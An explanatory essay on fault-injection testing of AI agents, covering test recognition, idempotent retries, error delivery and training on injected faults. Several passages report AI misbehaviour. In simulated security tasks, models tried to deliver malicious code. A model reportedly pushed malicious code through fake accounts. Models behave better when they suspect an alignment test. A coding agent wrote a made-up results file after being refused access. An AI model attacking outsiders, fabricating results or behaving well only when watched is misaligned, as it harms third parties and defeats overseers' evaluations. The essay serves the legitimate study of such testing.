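A live experiment on an agent that only searches and answers questions can look much like Netflix's, although a wrong answer may still mislead someone. If the agent makes payments, deletes data or contacts people, engineers should find most weaknesses outside the live system first, then use refundable bookings or the company's own accounts for the live trial. Even a system that prevents duplicate bookings by letting the airline recognise a repeated request needs this kind of test, because it works only if the agent and the airline both handle the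 request as expected.

In *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, AWS recommends running fault experiments on agents at least monthly, outside production. But its general advice for cloud systems is to move on to production where feasible. In both cases, engineers should write down the expected result first. For agents, a failed test should block the release of a new version. AWS also suggests quarterly game days in a production-like environment.

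The monthly schedule is a rule of thumb, and AWS offers no measurements to support it. A team that changes its agent's model or instructions every week has good reason to test more often. Most of the faults AWS suggests, such as failed machines, broken network connections and limits on requests, are the kind that Chaos Monkey's successors already inject. A team that followed the advice exactly could still miss a tool that returns plausible but wrong values.

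### When a model recognises the test

Every method that makes the surroundings less real also makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. A model may recognise this without saying so, and researchers can measure recognition only indirectly, by reading the model's written reasoning or by asking it.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two forms of awareness. In simulation awareness, a model recognises that its surroundings are artificial, for example when it states that a website is fake. It might then do things it would not do to real people, so the test would make it look more dangerous than it is. In evaluation awareness, a model recognises that somebody is checking its conduct. If it then behaves better than usual, the test would make it look safer than it is.

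Two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, could already tell tests from real use when asked, though the Opus version raised the subject less often unprompted. Small clues can be enough for a model to recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the organisation's name and inferred a staff member's identity, despite some initial countermeasures.

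The most detailed figures come from AISI's October investigation. The researchers gave eight models 100 simulated security tasks, with Claude Opus 5 running the simulation, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also read the models' full reasoning.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
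| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models did so in less than 10%. Astra's attacks still broke the rules of the simulated task, but its 32% rate may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. The researchers left Astra out of their re-creation of the July incident because they could not trust the comparison.

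Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the task was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and attacked far less. They may have attacked less because they were better trained or because they were better at recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. AISI can't separate the two explanations using its own data, because recognition and training changed together from one model to the next.

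There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts from the re-created incident and found that models that suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack. This is only a correlation, and thinking more carefully might make a model more likely both to notice the test and to refuse. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real barely changed its behaviour, at least until the researchers added the explicit prohibition.

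Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. During the July incident, one agent reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real" but still treated its developers as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often supported such conclusions with poor evidence. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was artificial because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, which many human programmers use. In a live trial, such a mistake could make an agent less careful with real customers. The researchers therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said the situation was simulated.

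### What recognition does to a control group

A control group removes the effect of a system recognizing that it is being tested only if recognition is equally common in both groups and has the same effect in each. An injected fault can easily make recognition more common in the group that receives it, since an odd error message may be what reveals the test.

Return to the lost confirmation. Say that an agent that doesn't recognise the test books twice in 2% of normal runs and 20% of runs with the fault, so the fault's true effect is 18 percentage points. An agent that does recognise it checks everything and books twice in only 2% of runs, with or without the fault. If the fault leads the agent to recognise the test in 60% of runs, the experimental group's rate is

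0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%

The control group's rate is still 2%, so the engineers measure an effect of 7.2 points, less than half the true one. Recognition can also make the effect look larger than it is. If the agent books twice in 50% of the runs where it decides that the airline is fake, the experimental group's rate becomes 38% and the apparent effect is 36 points, twice the true one.

Leaving out the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility of an alignment test while working, but when researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true figure is uncertain. Removing runs would also make the comparison unfair, because the fault would have influenced which ones the engineers removed.

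It is better to make the fault hard to spot. Engineers can copy the wording and timing of real error messages from their logs, and use real customers' requests in shadow runs. They can also give the control group a harmless message that looks just as unusual, such as a notice that the airline will carry out maintenance next week. If they then ask the same open question after every run in both groups, they can see whether the fault made the system more likely to recognize the test.

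## Can a weakness found in a learned component be repaired?

When a ChAP experiment showed that a timeout was too long, Netflix's engineers could shorten it and run the experiment again. A timeout is a single setting, and engineers can check which calls it affects. They usually can't correct a model this way. Suppose an agent books a second ticket whenever a confirmation gets lost. No single weight among the model's billions causes that behaviour, and each weight also contributes to many others. More training may remove the behaviour, but it may also change how the agent handles other errors, or teach it only to recognise the error message used in the experiment.

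Engineers can instead repair the software around the model without changing the model itself. For example, they can add a second route for evidence, which kept many tasks from failing in the experiments on messages between agents.

### Making a retry safe

Double bookings have an old remedy, idempotency, which makes it safe to repeat a request. The software attaches an identifier to each action and sends the same one with every retry, so the airline can recognise the repeat and return the original booking instead of making another.

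In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how well this protects an agent. Xu's program carries out an agent's tool calls on a test database of alerts, support tickets and cases. The full version records each action in a ledger before sending it, and the database uses the identifiers to reject repeats. After a crash, the program checks with the database whether the action went through (reconciliation). Xu compared this version with three simpler ones and with versions that lacked one group of protections. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost replies and failed writes to disk. A separate record in the database showed what had actually happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the main counts were identical.

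| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated action after a crash or a replayed request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Repeated action after a lost or late reply | 0 of 100 | 66 of 100 in each simpler version |
| Unknown outcome after a crash that followed the action | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger functions |

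Without reconciliation, the program still didn't repeat any actions, but it couldn't determine whether an interrupted action had happened. For example, a traveller would not pay twice for a booking, but the agent couldn't confirm whether the first booking existed.

The full version handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only if evidence had been saved, so when Xu injected faults into the evidence-saving step, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

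Xu used 96 recorded model replies, so the trials test the program around the model, not what a model would do next. If an agent reacted to a lost confirmation by buying from another seller, that would be a new request, which the identifier doesn't cover. The replies also came from only 24 cases, so the thousands of trials provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the tests with lost or late replies, the full version did better than the simplest one in eight of 12 cases and equally well in the other four. Xu also built the database used in the trials, and a real airline might ignore the identifier.

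### Changing how an error is delivered

Engineers can also change what the model reads after a fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of tool error. The right response was to retry after a temporary error, to correct the call after a fixable one, and to stop and tell the user after a permanent one.

Agents normally see an error in the tool's reply. In the first experiment, five of six models each retried after at most 37% of temporary errors. The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error at the end of the user's request, adding that a retry should work. With these changes, all six models retried every time.

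This repair made the model worse at handling permanent errors. In a later experiment, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors with the usual delivery, but after only 2% with the new one. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. An engineer who retested only temporary errors would have missed the problem.

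The researchers built the safer form into the software that runs the models, using fixed rules to detect and classify errors. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool faults, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Scores without faults barely changed. ToolMaze counts stopping as success when a fault is permanent, so part of the gain isn't extra completed work. On Kraishan's 24 tasks, which include plausible wrong values as well as explicit errors, the change made no measurable difference.

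Poor fault detection was a major limit. The rules gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. Software given the exact type of each fault did better by another 17 to 19 points.

In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the new delivery, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a made-up results file in five.

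In all these runs, the model chose the most probable next word, so the effect might differ with ordinary sampling. The advice to retry could also lead an agent to book or pay twice. The researchers recommend giving that advice only when a repeat is safe, so this repair may need the protections that Xu tested.

### Training on injected faults

Developers can also change the model itself. In fine-tuning, they train it on worked examples, such as a tool error followed by a good response. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

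Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, compared a repair around the model with one inside it. They worked with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on retail customer-service tasks. Each tool call had up to a 40% chance of a random fault, with at most five per task. The repair around the model was a set of notes listing alternative tools, rules for when to retry or stop, and estimates of how often tasks recovered from each kind of fault. The repair inside it was reinforcement learning with injected faults. These are the success rates on 402 tasks that the researchers kept out of training:

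| Version | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Notes only | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Training only | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Notes and training | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The notes helped more than twice as much as the training, and neither noticeably hurt performance on ordinary tasks. But after each task, the software updated its estimates using the benchmark's result for that task, which a live service often wouldn't have.

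The notes worked best when the agent received an error message. They raised success after timeouts from 12.4% to 32.5%, but when a tool returned a false fact, success fell from 33.8% to 29.2%. Adding the training raised success in the false-fact case to 39.8%. Training may be more useful for silent faults, although the researchers trained each model only once, so another run might give different results.

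### Do the gains extend to unseen faults?

The gains from retail training in *Bench2Robust* carried over only partly to other tasks. Scores rose by 2.7 points on airline tasks with faults and by 1.5 points on a general tool-use benchmark, but there was no clear gain on telecoms tasks.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on typing errors, duplicate tool names, misleading tool labels and similar problems, but not on runtime errors, such as a tool timing out. They compared it with a model trained by the same method on clean tasks. Runtime errors lowered the clean-trained model's score by 31.5 points and the fault-trained model's by 23.1. Without faults, the two scored almost the same, at 63.8% and 64.3%.

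Much of this improvement came from the newly trained model stopping less often. After a runtime error, it stopped without calling a tool 240 times, compared with 380 for the other model, but it made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428. That trade-off is good for an agent that searches a catalogue, but may not be for one that spends money.

Another test measured accuracy when tools had misleading labels. The model trained on clean data scored 18.8%. Training on other kinds of problem raised this to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%. Training only on other problems therefore produced a little over a third of the gain achieved when misleading labels were included.

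*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper division between the weaknesses that fine-tuning repaired in a 7-billion-parameter model and those it didn't. After training on examples of impossible tasks, the model refused 99.2% of such tasks, but its accuracy still fell by 36.5 points when a tool's output directed it to a different tool. Training on examples of unexpected tool feedback, such as these redirections, reduced that drop to 3.2 points, but the model refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks. It handled both well only after training that included both kinds of example.

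*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains, from fine-tuning models on more than 50,000 examples with injected failures. One model's recovery rate rose from 23.8% to 89.7%, but it was only 61.4% when the agent could not consult a separate list of past failures. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the results, so the test may not closely resemble real tools. The recovery rates for unseen errors are the same as those in the main results, so they are poor evidence that the training generalises.

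The method in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns a model's own failed tool calls into new practice tasks, so developers don't have to choose every fault in advance. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

Too many faults in training can hurt ordinary performance. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with unclear user requests and faulty tool replies. They disturbed at most half of the practice runs and made the problems harder as the model improved. On food-delivery tasks with such disturbances, the model scored 21.5%, compared with 16.0% when it was trained the same way but without disturbances. Its score on undisturbed tasks also rose slightly, from 21.25% to 22.25%. When the researchers disturbed every practice run, the scores fell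 to 13.25% on disturbed tasks and 14.75% on undisturbed ones.

### What a new version can undo

A repair inside a model applies only to that model's current weights. If the developer trains a new version, engineers can't assume that the repair, or even the original weakness, is still there.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Qwen3.5-9B scored 70.9% without faults and the older Qwen3-8B scored 67.3%. With runtime errors, the newer model scored about 29% and the older one 38%. The models differ in size as well as version, so this isn't a controlled test of an update. Still, a company that compared only their fault-free scores would probably have chosen the model that copes worse with errors. Even a small amount of extra training can make a model cope worse with problems. The model that Lv and colleagues used refused 12.2% of impossible tasks before fine-tuning on successful examples and 0.2% afterward.

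An update can also change whether a repair made outside the model works. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, adding one sentence of advice to the tool's reply raised the retry rate after temporary errors from 0% to 8% for Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 97% for Qwen3.5-9B. An airline's check for repeated identifiers doesn't depend on how a model reads advice, so it is more likely to keep working after an update. Engineers still need to test it with the new model, which may respond differently to a lost confirmation.

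Netflix ran experiments continuously because its engineers kept changing code and settings. A change to an agent's model, its instructions or the framework that runs it is an equally good reason to repeat them. Regular experiments are still useful between such changes, because tools and customers' requests change even while the weights stay the same.

Repeating the tests for 20 faults, with one shared control group, takes about 9,000 runs for each new version. This assumes 430 runs per group, enough to detect a fall in success from 95% to 90%. Engineers should expect about one false alarm among the 20 comparisons and repeat a surprising result before rejecting the version.

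### Training for the test

A fixed set of faults makes it easy to compare versions, but developers can end up training for it. If they train a model until it passes tests on the same 20 faults, its score will rise whether it has learned to check for an existing booking or just to recognise 20 error messages. Similarly, staff can learn to spot their employer's fake phishing emails without getting better at spotting real ones. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the engineers who find a weakness naturally pass their examples to the people who train the model.

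Developers can hold some faults back from training for use in testing, and vary the wording, the timing and the affected tool. Testing with new wordings of a timeout message shows whether the model memorised the old ones. To find out whether it learned to recover from errors more generally, developers have to leave timeouts out of training altogether, as *AgentRobustBench* did with all runtime errors.

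Held-back faults also become a less reliable test with reuse, even if no model trains on them. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on the same 100 held-back runs and releases the best. If every version's true success rate is 80%, the best score will still average about 86% through luck alone. Developers can get a fairer estimate by testing the chosen version on faults they have not used before, such as ones copied from recent incidents.
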